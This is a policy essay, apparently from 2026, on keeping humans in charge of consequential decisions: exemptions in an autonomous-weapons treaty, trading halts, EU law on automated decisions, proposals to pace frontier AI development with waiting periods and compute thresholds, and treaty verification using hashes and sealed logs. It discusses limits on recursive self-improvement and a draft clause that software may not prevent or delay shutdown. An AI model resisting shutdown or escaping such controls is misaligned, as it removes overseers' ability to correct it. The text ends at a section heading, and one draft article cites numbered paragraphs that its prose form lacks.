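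Ordinary attacks can also benefit from a delay for human review. Suppose an army plans to attack 100 vehicles, five of which are carrying civilians. If it waits ten minutes, its reviewers will identify four of those five, but 20 of the 95 military vehicles will drive away. The army should wait if the vehicles are taking food to a garrison that will still be there next week. But if they are taking rockets to a launcher within range of a town, waiting could lead to more civilian deaths than it prevents.

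The case for delay is strongest before fighting starts, when waiting an hour may do little military harm and a mistake could start a war. A rule that requires the same delay in every situation would therefore be a poor one.

### What trading halts can teach

Financial markets have tried imposing delays on fast software. The flash crash of 6 May 2010 mostly ended within about half an hour. In a joint report that September, the two American market regulators attributed much of the disruption to a program selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program set its selling rate by trading volume, regardless of price. Fast trading programs bought the contracts and resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the first program sell faster. Others have disputed how much that one seller mattered.

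At 2.45 p.m., an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose. Many individual shares kept falling on other exchanges for several more minutes, and a few sold for a penny each. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

Regulators then introduced wider halts. From June 2010, trading in a large company's shares paused for five minutes if the price moved by 10 percent within five minutes. Later rules set a band around each share's recent price and stopped the whole market for 15 minutes if the main index fell by 7 percent. The 7 percent rule halted American trading four times in March 2020.

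Trading halts can also make a panic worse. In January 2016 China began pausing stock trading for 15 minutes when the market fell 5 percent and closing it for the day when the fall reached 7 percent. Investors rushed to sell before they were locked in, and the market reached both limits twice in four days. The authorities then dropped the scheme.

A rule that autonomous patrol boats must stop firing after the first shots would work much like a trading halt.

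But an exchange can halt everyone trading on it at once, and nobody has that power over two navies. Each navy would have to build the pause into its own boats and trust that the other had done the same. The Chicago halt also didn't stop trading elsewhere, and a pause for boats would be just as incomplete if aircraft and shore batteries kept firing. A sinking is also irreversible, unlike the absurd trades, which exchanges could cancel the same evening.

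An enemy might even trigger the pause on purpose by firing one shot, then attack once the other fleet had stopped. Or, like the Chinese investors, each side might hurry to strike before the pause began. To prevent this, the boats would have to remain able to shoot down incoming missiles during the pause, but need human approval to fire at other boats.

The comparison therefore supports automatic pauses at a tense frontier in peacetime, when both governments want to avoid a battle, but gives little support to them in open war. It is also weaker evidence about human judgment than it seems, because the five-second pause helped the market but gave people too little time to think much about it.

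### Exemptions for speed

A treaty that requires humans to decide on attacks will need some exceptions for speed. Drafters can write these exceptions in four main ways, but each type of exception can expand until the rule restricts very little.

The exemption for **defence against incoming munitions** has the best justification, because the enemy's attack determines how much time there is to respond and the target is usually an object. Ukraine already uses AI to guide some interceptor drones. A New York Times report reposted by JL (2026) mentions dozens of AI-assisted strikes on Shahed-type attack drones since November 2025. The need is urgent. *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* (Zoria, 2026) reports that almost half of jet-powered drones still get through.

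Armies would probably stretch the exemption from munitions in flight to the people and equipment behind them. A gun that destroys a shell in flight saves lives, but destroying the howitzer before it fires again saves more, and the howitzer has a crew. Similarly, an army could attack a drone's pilot a few kilometres away, or the lorry that brings the pilot more drones. It could justify each of these attacks as defence against incoming munitions, although the last would be an ordinary strike on a supply road. The treaty text should therefore limit the exemption to uncrewed objects already in flight.

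An officer can approve in advance an area, a period, a type of target and a maximum number of attacks, and the software then acts within those limits. This suits air defence and perhaps a strike on warships far from civilian traffic. One Ukrainian company told CSIS it was working towards drones that could fly without communications and find and attack targets within a specified zone.

The danger here is that the limits may be too broad. An approval for two square kilometres and one hour is a real decision, but one that covers an entire front for a month is closer to a policy. So is a one-hour approval that an officer renews 700 times without looking at it. The treaty should set maximum areas and durations, and require new information about civilians before any renewal.

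Under a **human veto**, the weapon reports what it will attack and proceeds unless somebody objects. The results differ greatly from those of an approval rule when reviewers have more targets than they can check. The three reviewers who receive 300 targets an hour can't get to 120 of them. An approval rule makes those 120 wait, while a veto rule lets the army attack them without review.

When a weapon fires unless a supervisor vetoes it, the time allowed for the veto can shrink from a minute to five seconds while each supervisor watches more weapons. A supervisor whose link is jammed cannot veto at all. This arrangement is reasonable for intercepting drones above a base, but a weapon should attack people only if a supervisor approves.

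Setting stricter rules for attack than for defence appeals to common sense, but a treaty would have to define defence by what the weapon hits and where, not by who started the war. Nearly every government says it is defending itself, and Ukraine is defending itself even when it strikes a refinery more than a thousand kilometres inside Russia. International humanitarian law doesn't make the distinction, since Additional Protocol I counts violence against an enemy as an attack "whether in offence or in defence".

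The worst exemption would be a general one that applied whenever there was "insufficient time for human approval". An army could create the shortage itself by employing three reviewers where it needed six, or by letting its software nominate more targets. A better set of exceptions might read:

> 1. Software may engage an uncrewed munition in flight without human approval of that engagement if the munition threatens the people or place the system protects.
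> 2. An officer must first approve the system's area and hours of operation. The approval lasts no more than twelve hours, and each renewal requires a new check for civilian traffic.
> 3. Paragraph 1 does not permit an attack on the munition's launcher or on the people who fired or control the munition.
> 4. A Party may not omit human approval because of a shortage of reviewers or the number of targets its own software proposes.
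> 5. A weapon that loses contact with its operator may, within 30 seconds of the last contact, complete an attack on a specific target the operator has chosen. It may not choose another target.
> 6. Each Party shall report every year how many engagements it made under paragraph 1 and what they hit.

Paragraph 5 would allow most terminal guidance but not the longest flights after a lost signal. A weapon flying at 25 metres a second covers 750 metres in 30 seconds, so a company that sells a 2,000-metre lock would object. Negotiators might settle on a longer time limit for targets in open country and a shorter one in towns.

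Paragraph 1 would also leave out crewed aircraft, which some air forces would find hard to accept. A bomber can approach as fast as a missile, and the ship may be lost while an officer decides whether to approve the shot. But a system that can fire at crewed aircraft without approval could repeat the mistake that killed the crew of the Tornado in 2003. A government that insists on including bombers should at least have to show that its radar could not have given the officer another minute.

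## Reserving decisions in AI development and civilian administration

The European Union already reserves some civilian decisions for people by law. Its courts have also had to deal with reviewers who approve whatever the computer recommends, a problem that the Geneva text leaves open. Companies that build advanced AI face few rules of this kind, but several proposals from 2025 and 2026 would take some of their most important decisions away from them.

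### Automated decisions in European law

Since 25 May 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects on them or, like the refusal of a loan, affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still give their side, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

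The word "solely" weakens the rule, because a bank could escape it by having a clerk click to approve each refusal. European regulators partly closed this loophole with guidelines that require a reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied the same idea to Uber, which had dismissed drivers for alleged fraud. The court treated the dismissals as automated because human involvement was little more than symbolic.

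The EU's Court of Justice went further that December, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The agency only calculated scores and left the lending decisions to banks. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. A weapons treaty could apply the same test to decision-support systems. Software that nominates targets would then count as choosing them if officers drew strongly on its lists. The test would be harder to apply in war, because the victim of a wrongful strike may be dead and an army's files are secret, whereas a rejected borrower can sue and obtain the bank's files.

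A right to complain is also poor protection against one error repeated many thousands of times. From 2015 an Australian government programme, later known as Robodebt, averaged people's yearly income to estimate their fortnightly earnings, and demanded repayment of benefits based on those estimates. A federal judge found in 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. Each demand affected one person and could be cancelled, so it would have scored low on the tests of scale and reversibility, but the decision to start the programme was the one that most needed careful human judgement.

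Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets design requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, including those used in hiring, policing and access to public benefits. The people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard its output and stop it. For remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it.

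The word "separately" makes this requirement go beyond the two-key system in a missile control centre. But the second check adds little if both reviewers rely on the same blurred photograph, as with two sensors that report an attack, so a treaty should also require them to use different evidence.

EU or national law can waive the second reviewer as disproportionate for police, border and asylum authorities, which are among the most likely users. The Act also excludes AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but that year the European Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

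### Four decisions in building a model

Proposals for advanced AI mostly concern four decisions:

- Starting a very large training run. Once a model exists, someone can steal or copy its weights, the numbers that make it work.
- Letting a model help build a much stronger successor.
- Releasing a model. A company can withdraw one that it runs on its own computers, but not one whose weights it has published.
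- Shutting a model down, which people must be able to do even if the model is in the middle of a task.

Requiring "a human" to decide when to train and release a model would change little at present, because executives already do. The dispute is about which humans should decide, and most proposals would give a government at least a veto. However, a company may let models take over its research one task at a time, without anyone ever deciding to hand it over.

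The July 2026 open letter "Pacing the Frontier" has the mildest terms. In it, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, but they did not ask for a particular limit.

In November, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, outlined a law based on five principles: risk assessment, testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement and a slower pace for the industry as a whole (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes the main terms. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model, meaning one of the most advanced, or began using it internally. Government agencies or licensed organisations would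 test it. The government could block its release and its internal training if the risk to the public was unacceptable, but only through a defined administrative process.

The fifth principle would block models that reach certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security" (quoted in Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). This principle is the closest of the five to a reserved decision, because someone would have to judge whether safety had improved enough. A treaty would need to name that person or body.

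### What a waiting period would slow

The speed limit is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human involvement. Developers could not use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future ones until a waiting period had passed. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted only 14, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). Anthropic exempts safety and security work from its wait, as Parekh (2026) explains in *AI*.

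Suppose the next model would take *D* days to develop with the old model's help, and the new model makes the same work *s* times as fast. If developers must do without the new model for the first *W* days, the total time is

$$T = W + \frac{D-W}{s}$$

The table gives the result in days when *D* is 180.

| Wait | New model doubles the speed | New model makes work ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 18 |
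| 14 days | 97 | 31 |
| 60 days | 120 | 72 |
| 90 days | 135 | 99 |

A wait therefore slows progress only a little while AI gives researchers moderate help, but slows it a great deal once AI speeds them up enormously. That supports Amodei's argument that even a short wait would keep self-improvement from "accelerating out of control". The real delay would be smaller than in the table, because a company could spend the wait preparing experiments for the new model to run.

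The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that there would be six more generations of Claude between the start of self-improvement and a critical level of capability. Six 14-day waits would add at most 84 days to that period, while six 90-day waits would add up to 540, enough time to learn something about each model before it builds the next.

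A waiting period has two gaps that a treaty should close. First, it expires automatically, so on day 91 the company may use the model whatever the evaluators have found, unless the government steps in. The treaty should require a person's approval at the end of the wait. Second, a company could avoid the wait by producing many models, each only slightly better than the one before. The treaty should therefore require every new model to be compared with the last one that went through a full wait.

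### Bans

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. Banning precursors addresses a real difficulty, since a ban that takes effect only once a superintelligence exists comes too late. But precursors are easy to define too broadly, and the magazine *Reason* claimed in a November headline that the bill would criminalise today's AI.

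Casar has said that a narrower ban, only on recursive self-improvement, is a priority for the next Congress. It would not affect existing products, but its definition could repeat a weakness of the Geneva text. If the ban covers only self-improvement that happens "without human involvement", a company can comply by having one engineer approve each step the software proposes.

A ban could instead depend on how much of the research AI does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking that share, along with how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. These measures would be useful to report, but a legal limit on AI's share would be awkward. If software writes 95 percent of the code but people choose every experiment, people keep more control than if they write the code for experiments that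 software chose. Yet counting lines of code would make the second arrangement look safer.

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, published a complete draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead it. The draft prohibits training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and permits runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ only under monitoring. The maximum for further training of an existing model is lower, at 10²³. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, advanced AI chips from 2022, would have to keep it in a registered facility. The draft also restricts research that would make training more efficient.

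These numbers are consistent with each other, since sixteen H100s running at 40 percent of their top speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second each would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. But they would pass 10²² in 18 days, so a group with a small unregistered cluster could do work that the treaty is meant to monitor. Governments would also have to do far more under these limits than under Amodei's plan, since some companies had already trained models with well over 10²⁴ operations when the draft appeared.

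### Operations as the unit of a treaty

A compute threshold is practical for a rule about starting a training run, because a company knows beforehand roughly how many operations the run will take but learns what the model can do only during training or afterwards. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's SB 53 sets the threshold for frontier models at 10²⁶.

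In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, revealed that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). Some of those models had advanced the frontier. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that a threshold of 10²⁶ alone could miss capable models, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). Anthropic had called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June it has recommended 10²⁵.

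Lowering the number buys less time than it seems to. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that algorithmic efficiency was improving about sixfold a year. If so, a threshold that is to catch the same capability must fall at the same rate:

$$C_t = \frac{C_0}{6^t}$$

Here *C₀* is today's threshold and *t* is the time in years. Efficiency gains would offset a tenfold cut in about 15 months, when 10²⁵ operations would produce what 10²⁶ produce today. They would overtake the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ in about two and a half years, which explains why its drafters also wanted to restrict research on efficiency.

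Some people think Kaplan's figures make any agreement that relies on counting chips unworkable. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) points out that such plans assume inspectors will monitor every cluster big enough to matter. If dangerous models need less computing power, more clusters will escape monitoring. Another user replied that the figures describe only "most" models, so the strongest ones may have used more than 10²⁶. That seems right, and it means a threshold could still catch the leading models for a time. But it doesn't show that a threshold would catch models a year behind them, which may also be dangerous.

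OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that companies adopt common limits based partly on another measure, pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text before its later training. A company would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Loss falls when algorithms improve, so a limit based on it would reflect progress that a count of operations misses. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls pretraining loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. One is that it is unaffected by reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems, so a company could stay within the limit and still produce a much more capable model.

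*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes limiting the share of a company's computing power that goes to making models more capable. In its example, that share falls from 66 percent to 20 percent, and more than half of the company's computing power serves customers. This avoids having to set a maximum size for a single training run. But if the company keeps adding chips, 20 percent of the new stock may soon exceed 66 percent of the old one, so the rule would also need a ceiling on total computing power.

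Baker and colleagues argue more generally that proof of a training run's size would not show that the size limit achieved its purpose. A threshold is more useful as a reason to examine a model than as a certificate that the model is safe.

### The nearest Cold War forms

Most of these proposals have a Cold War relative, though each comparison breaks down somewhere.

| Proposal | Nearest form | Where the likeness fails |
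|---|---|---|
| Maximum operations per training run | Test limit: the 1974 treaty that capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons | An explosion shakes the ground in other countries, and a kiloton does not grow more powerful each year |
| Maximum share of computing for capability research | Cap: the launcher limits in SALT I | The same chips can serve customers in the morning and train a model at night |
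| Ban on superintelligence or self-improvement | Ban: the Biological Weapons Convention | Governments knew what a biological weapon was |
| Notice before a training run | Notification: the 1988 agreement on missile launches | A rival can see a missile that nobody announced |
| Wait before a model helps build the next | Pause: the nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961 | The moratorium stopped testing, while a wait stops only one use of a finished model |

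The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests is the most instructive of these. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely breaches, based on seismic estimates that other experts disputed. The argument over tests near the limit lasted for years, even though the limit applied to a physical quantity that could be measured from outside the country.

Notification would be the easiest form to start with. In his essay, Amodei welcomes steps the White House took in September 2026 towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Like the hotline of 1963, this one would impose no limits, but it could stop one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack.

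### Capture, lost benefits and rivals who stay out

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. He meant that a company was seeking rules that would suit it. Dave Karpf objects in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), a response to Amodei's first essay on the subject, that Anthropic was winning the race whose pace it wanted to set. A rule that slows everyone equally does keep the leader ahead.

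Amodei replies that he wants a law because nobody should trust big technology companies to regulate themselves. McCandlish adds that a threshold of 10²⁵ might burden Anthropic more than most others, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as also opposing letting compliance protect companies from lawsuits. These terms make simple self-interest a less likely explanation. Companies could still shape the definitions, so a treaty should have people whom the companies don't pay define phrases such as "significantly greater capabilities".

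Delay also harms people who are waiting for cures. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalls that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and predicts that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, a delay of even a few months matters to many patients, though he argues that progress would still seem fast. Thresholds based on training compute can also exempt some specialised tools. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 3 × 10²¹ operations to train, below even the strict draft treaty's monitoring threshold. But general models increasingly do scientific work, so exempting specialised ones would preserve only part of the benefit.

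The hardest objection concerns rivals who do not join. Amodei would hold China back with export controls on chips, blocks on remote access to data centres and better protection of American models. That may give American companies room to slow down on their own, but it would make a treaty harder to reach. SALT rested on rough equality, and China has little reason to sign an agreement paired with a plan to keep it behind.

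The economist Li Gan modelled the problem in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026). In his example, a rival six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that stops, because about four-fifths of the rival's initial progress comes from the leader's ideas, and fewer of these are left to use as the gap closes. A short pause by one country is therefore safer than it looks. But some domestic rules backfire if the rival keeps racing. For example, a delay before new models are allowed to do research lowers the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe but raises the overall chance of one, because the rival catches up while both are at a dangerous stage.

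A pause by both countries avoids this but weakens with time. Gan tests "Plan A", a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China stop AI development at the level of top human experts in 2035 and restart in 2040. Computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so a country that cheated could catch up ever faster. After two years, the 12 months have shrunk to 5.7. Each side needs about 6.9 months to make the threat of a response worthwhile, so the agreement fails after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, still far short of the planned five years.

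Gan acknowledges that the inputs come from a scenario, so the exact figures are not a sound basis for planning. The mechanism is more convincing than the dates. It suggests that a long pause must also limit the growth of computing power, which the strict draft treaty attempts and Amodei's plan does not.

### A draft article

An article for states that want to begin with modest limits might read:

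> (1) A developer shall notify its government 60 days before it starts a training run of more than 10²⁵ operations, counting every stage of training, and the government shall inform the other Parties. (2) The Parties shall review this threshold every six months. (3) A model whose training exceeds the threshold, or that reaches a capability listed in the annex, may not enter use inside or outside the company until a named public official has approved it. (4) For 90 days after training, nobody may use such a model to develop a more capable one. After that, this use requires a separate approval. (5) Publishing a model's weights requires a separate approval. (6) A person must be able to stop the model at any time, and software may not prevent or delay this. Software may stop the model by itself, but only a person may restart it.

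Paragraph 3 covers the efficient model that paragraph 1 would miss, but officials would learn of it only after training. Paragraph 4 does not restrict safety research, so companies would probably describe as much of their work as possible as safety research. Making a model follow instructions more reliably may well also make it more useful, so the annex would need examples of work that does and does not count as safety research.

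Paragraph 6 depends on paragraph 5. A company can stop every copy of a model on its own machines but cannot stop the copies that strangers have downloaded, so approval to publish the weights is the last chance to keep the power to shut the model down.

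## Checking compliance when the limit lies in software

Inspectors could check compliance with missile treaties by counting missiles, but two drones that look identical can run different software. Even so, most proposals for checking that a person approves each attack adapt methods from those treaties.

### How inspectors checked missiles

At first, each superpower checked the other's compliance with systems it could operate without the other's help, mainly satellites, along with radars and radio receivers that tracked missile tests. SALT I and the ABM Treaty called these systems "national technical means of verification" and barred both sides from interfering with them or deliberately hiding weapons from them.

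Later treaties added exchanges of data, in which each side declared how many weapons it had and where it kept them. The other side could then check those numbers and locations with satellites and inspectors. Declarations also make cheating riskier, because finding one missile at an undeclared site proves a violation, even if nobody knows how many more there are.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres and provided for on-site inspections. By May 1991 the Soviet Union and the United States had destroyed 2,692 of these missiles, 1,846 Soviet and 846 American. The Soviet Union declared 133 sites and the United States 31, according to a State Department fact sheet of May 2001. Inspectors checked the declared figures, watched the missiles being destroyed and confirmed that sites had closed. They could also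 inspect at short notice, up to 20 times a year at first and 10 times a year by the end.

Some inspectors stayed permanently. The On-Site Inspection Agency's *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994) describes communities of up to 30 people outside the gates of missile plants at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah, where they checked the vehicles that came out.

The American envoy Steven Steiner said in May 2001 that the United States had made 540 inspections under the INF Treaty in 13 years and the other parties 311 (International Information Programs, *U.S. Envoy Welcomes Conclusion of INF Treaty Inspections*, 2001). A fact sheet issued five days earlier gives the American total as 851, probably by mistake, since that is the sum of Steiner's two figures. The On-Site Inspection Agency had counted only 452 American inspections by the mid-1990s, and the treaty then allowed no more than 15 short-notice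 visits a year.

All this worked because a missile is a physical object that inspectors can measure. In *The INF Treaty*, Lajoie recalls his inspectors measuring an SS-20 in its open canister before the missile was destroyed, and several of them sheltering inside the canister when a rainstorm interrupted the work.

Steiner said the inspections under the START treaties, which came later and covered long-range weapons, drew heavily on the INF model. New START allowed up to 18 inspections a year and gave each missile and bomber its own identification number. Inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads under covers that hid their design, so they learned little beyond the number of warheads, which the treaty limited.

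Since New START expired, Washington and Moscow have had to rely on satellites and intelligence. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned reports of a six-month informal understanding to do nothing drastic, which would have run out in August. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said talks on a replacement should have started "yesterday" because they would take so long (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

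### How the INF Treaty ended

Inspections under the INF treaty ended on 31 May 2001, as scheduled in the treaty, but its ban on missiles had no end date. The Arms Control Association's *Agreement to End INF Inspections Signed* explains that governments could still check compliance afterwards by satellite and other means of their own.

The United States later concluded that Russia had broken the ban with a cruise missile called the 9M729. It dated the violation to at least the mid-2000s in a statement reproduced in Equipo Nizkor's *U.S. Withdrawal from the INF Treaty on August 2, 2019* (2019). Washington made the accusation publicly in 2014 and left the treaty on 2 August 2019. Russia denied the charge (Dahlgren, *United States Withdraws from INF Treaty*, 2019). The White House had also cited China, which was free to build such missiles because it had never joined the treaty (Bugos, *U.S.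 Completes INF Treaty Withdrawal*, 2019).

Even if inspections had continued, they might have missed Russia's new missile, because by the 1990s the short-notice visits were to sites that had once held banned missiles, and a new one could be built and tested elsewhere. American intelligence found the missile anyway, and five years of accusations did not persuade Russia to give it up. Better verification would have given the United States stronger evidence but no new way to make Russia comply.

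### Two hundred drones

Inspectors rarely check everything. Suppose a treaty lets an army keep 200 drones of one type, provided that each requires human approval before it fires, but ten can fire without it. Inspectors choose 20 of the 200 at random and examine them thoroughly.

The chance that the first drone they open complies is 190 in 200. If it does, the chance for the next is 189 in 199, and so on down to 171 in 181 for the twentieth. Multiplied together, these give a 34 percent chance that all 20 comply, so the inspectors find at least one violator about 66 percent of the time. For a fleet of *N* drones with *V* violators and a sample of *n*, the chance is

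$$P = 1 - \binom{N-V}{n}\Big/\binom{N}{n}$$

This chance is good considering that inspectors examine only a tenth of the fleet. A later visit with a fresh sample raises it to about 88 percent. To reach 95 percent in one visit, inspectors would have to examine 51 drones. If only two drones break the rule, examining 20 gives just a 19 percent chance of finding one. Such a low chance matters little for missiles, since two extra ones seldom change the balance between large arsenals.

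The calculation assumes that a drone that broke the rule last week will still show the violation when an inspector examines it. This is reasonable for a missile that exceeds a length limit, but a drone's software can be different before, during and after a visit, so a clean result may hold only during the visit. If each violating drone has a 10 percent chance of still showing the violation when inspected, the inspectors' chance of finding one falls from 66 percent to about 10 percent. If that chance is zero, they will find nothing even if they examine all 200 drones.

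Software is easier to inspect than missiles in one respect, because an army normally runs the same version across a whole fleet. A thorough test of one copy could cover 200 drones, whereas inspectors must count each missile separately. But inspectors have no proof of which version was running between their visits. The missile treaties dealt with a similar problem with trucks and trains by freezing movement at a site once inspectors had named it.

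### Sealed records of each attack

In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, a 2013 working paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, Gubrud and Altmann consider it "virtually impossible" to verify that software contains no autonomous option. They would instead check whether a person ordered a particular attack.

Their scheme relies on a hash, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single bit of the file produces a different hash, and nobody can practically work back from the hash to the file. The scheme has five steps:

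1. The control station saves the data from just before and during the order to attack. This includes what the operator saw, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes for the operator and the responsible commander.
2. A "glass box", a device whose hardware and software are open to inspection, calculates a hash of this record and stores it with the time.
3. The station sends the hash and time to another glass box on the weapon, which separately records when the weapon fired.
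4. Inspectors collect the hashes and times on routine visits. The army keeps the records themselves.
5. After a disputed attack, the treaty's organisation asks the army for the record and calculates its hash again. If the two hashes match, nobody has altered the record.

Suppose a drone kills four people at a border post, and the army says an officer approved the strike. The control station stored a hash of its record at 14:06:41, and the drone's box recorded a missile launch at 14:06:58. The army hands over the record, which matches the hash, and the video shows the officer marking the post and confirming the attack. If the launch had come before the order, or if there were no hash, the army's account would be hard to believe.

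A match proves that the record existed at that moment and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't prove that the record was accurate when the station made it, and Gubrud and Altmann admit that linking a command to a particular person is difficult. But the video could show whether the officer studied the post for ten minutes or two seconds. These records would help to expose approvals given without real review, and would supply the traceability missing from the GGE's final report.

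A rival who stole the database could learn how many attacks an army made and when, because each hash comes with a time. That information is useful during a war, so Gubrud and Altmann are a little optimistic when they say that a thief would get "only strings of gibberish". The organisation could reduce the risk by waiting some months before collecting the hashes.

The larger difficulty is that the scheme suits aircraft that fire missiles and fly home. An exploding drone destroys its glass box, and jamming may stop the hash from reaching it, which leaves only the record at the control station. The scheme also requires every remotely operated weapon to be registered and open to periodic inspection. This is harder to imagine now than it was in 2013, because Ukraine can use 10,000 drones of one model in three months. For cheap drones, a treaty might have to be limited to registering the control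 stations.

### Committing to a software version

Hashes can also help inspectors determine what software ran between visits. Before an army installs a new version of its targeting software, it deposits the version's hash with the treaty's inspectors. Cryptographers call this a commitment. The army can't later claim that the hash came from a different program, and the inspectors learn nothing about how the program works.

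Each drone then keeps a sealed log of the versions it has run. Inspectors compare these logs with the deposited hashes when they visit. If the logs are reliable, inspectors can still detect a violation from the week before, and 20 random checks again have a 66 percent chance of finding at least one of ten violators.

The commitment must cover settings as well as code. A system that learns in the field changes its own file and therefore its hash, so the scheme works best alongside a rule against learning during a mission. Armies can still update their software often, since calculating a hash takes seconds. However, the deposit dates show how often the software changes, and an enemy might infer from three new versions in a week that the army has found a serious fault.

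A commitment shows which program ran but not what that program does, and it depends on a trustworthy way to read the machine. One candidate is secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software. Baker and colleagues examine secure boot for AI chips and call the record of such security features mixed at best, because researchers with small budgets have repeatedly defeated leading companies' features. Until the features improve, inspectors will have to examine some of the hardware for tampering.

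### Inquiries, hardware and tests

An inquiry after an incident concerns one attack, so it reveals much less than routine access to software would. The landmine and cluster-munition treaties already provide for investigations of suspected violations. But somebody must first have evidence, and a government at war may refuse to cooperate. Baker and colleagues point out that in nuclear non-proliferation, inspectors can treat a refusal as a sign of a violation. When the evidence is ambiguous, they suggest starting with a request for clarification, followed by closer inspection and then partial penalties.

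Inspectors can check limits on hardware without examining software. Gubrud and Altmann note that a ban on all uncrewed armed vehicles would be simple to check, since most of them have no room for a crew. But it would also forbid the remotely piloted drones that armies now depend on, so few states would accept it. A narrower limit, such as one on missile tubes, could still help. An uncrewed boat with four missile tubes can't attack forty ships, whatever its software does, and an inspector can count the tubes from the quay. Such a limit doesn't ensure that a human decides to fire, but it reduces the damage if the rule on human approval fails.

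Armies could also exchange results from agreed trials, such as how often a version of the software fired without approval and how quickly it stopped when ordered. Unlike a hash, these results show how the weapon behaves, but only in the situations tested. They can also reveal too much to an enemy, such as which decoys fool the weapon.

Confidential computing might limit what a test reveals. Special hardware runs an agreed program on encrypted data from two parties and releases only the result. A rival could try its own secret scenarios on the army's software and learn only whether the software passed. Baker and colleagues report that Britain's AI Security Institute has used the method in a pilot project with Anthropic, but they expect current versions to be vulnerable to hacking. Examining the software's inner workings can't yet replace tests. Fujimoto and Benz report that research on the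 inside of neural networks hasn't produced evidence that experts would universally accept.

These methods are stronger in combination, since a test result means little unless a hash ties it to the version in service. A treaty article might read:

A treaty article could require each party to deposit a hash of any new targeting software or settings with an inspectorate before a weapon uses them. Each weapon would keep a sealed log of the versions and settings it has used. Twice a year, inspectors could choose 20 weapons of each type at random and compare their logs with the deposited hashes. Each control station would also keep a sealed record of every order to attack, with a copy at another site. If a party presented evidence of an attack without human approval, the inspectorate could demand the record of that attack, and failure to produce it within 30 days would violate the article. Inspectors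 would report only whether the logs and records matched and whether a person ordered the attack.

Paragraph 3 requires a second copy so that an army can't claim that enemy fire destroyed the only one. Paragraph 5 will be the hardest to negotiate, because a government might have to show a rival's allies how it chose a target. Paragraph 6 would reassure that government only if it trusted the inspectors.

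### Six layers for AI development

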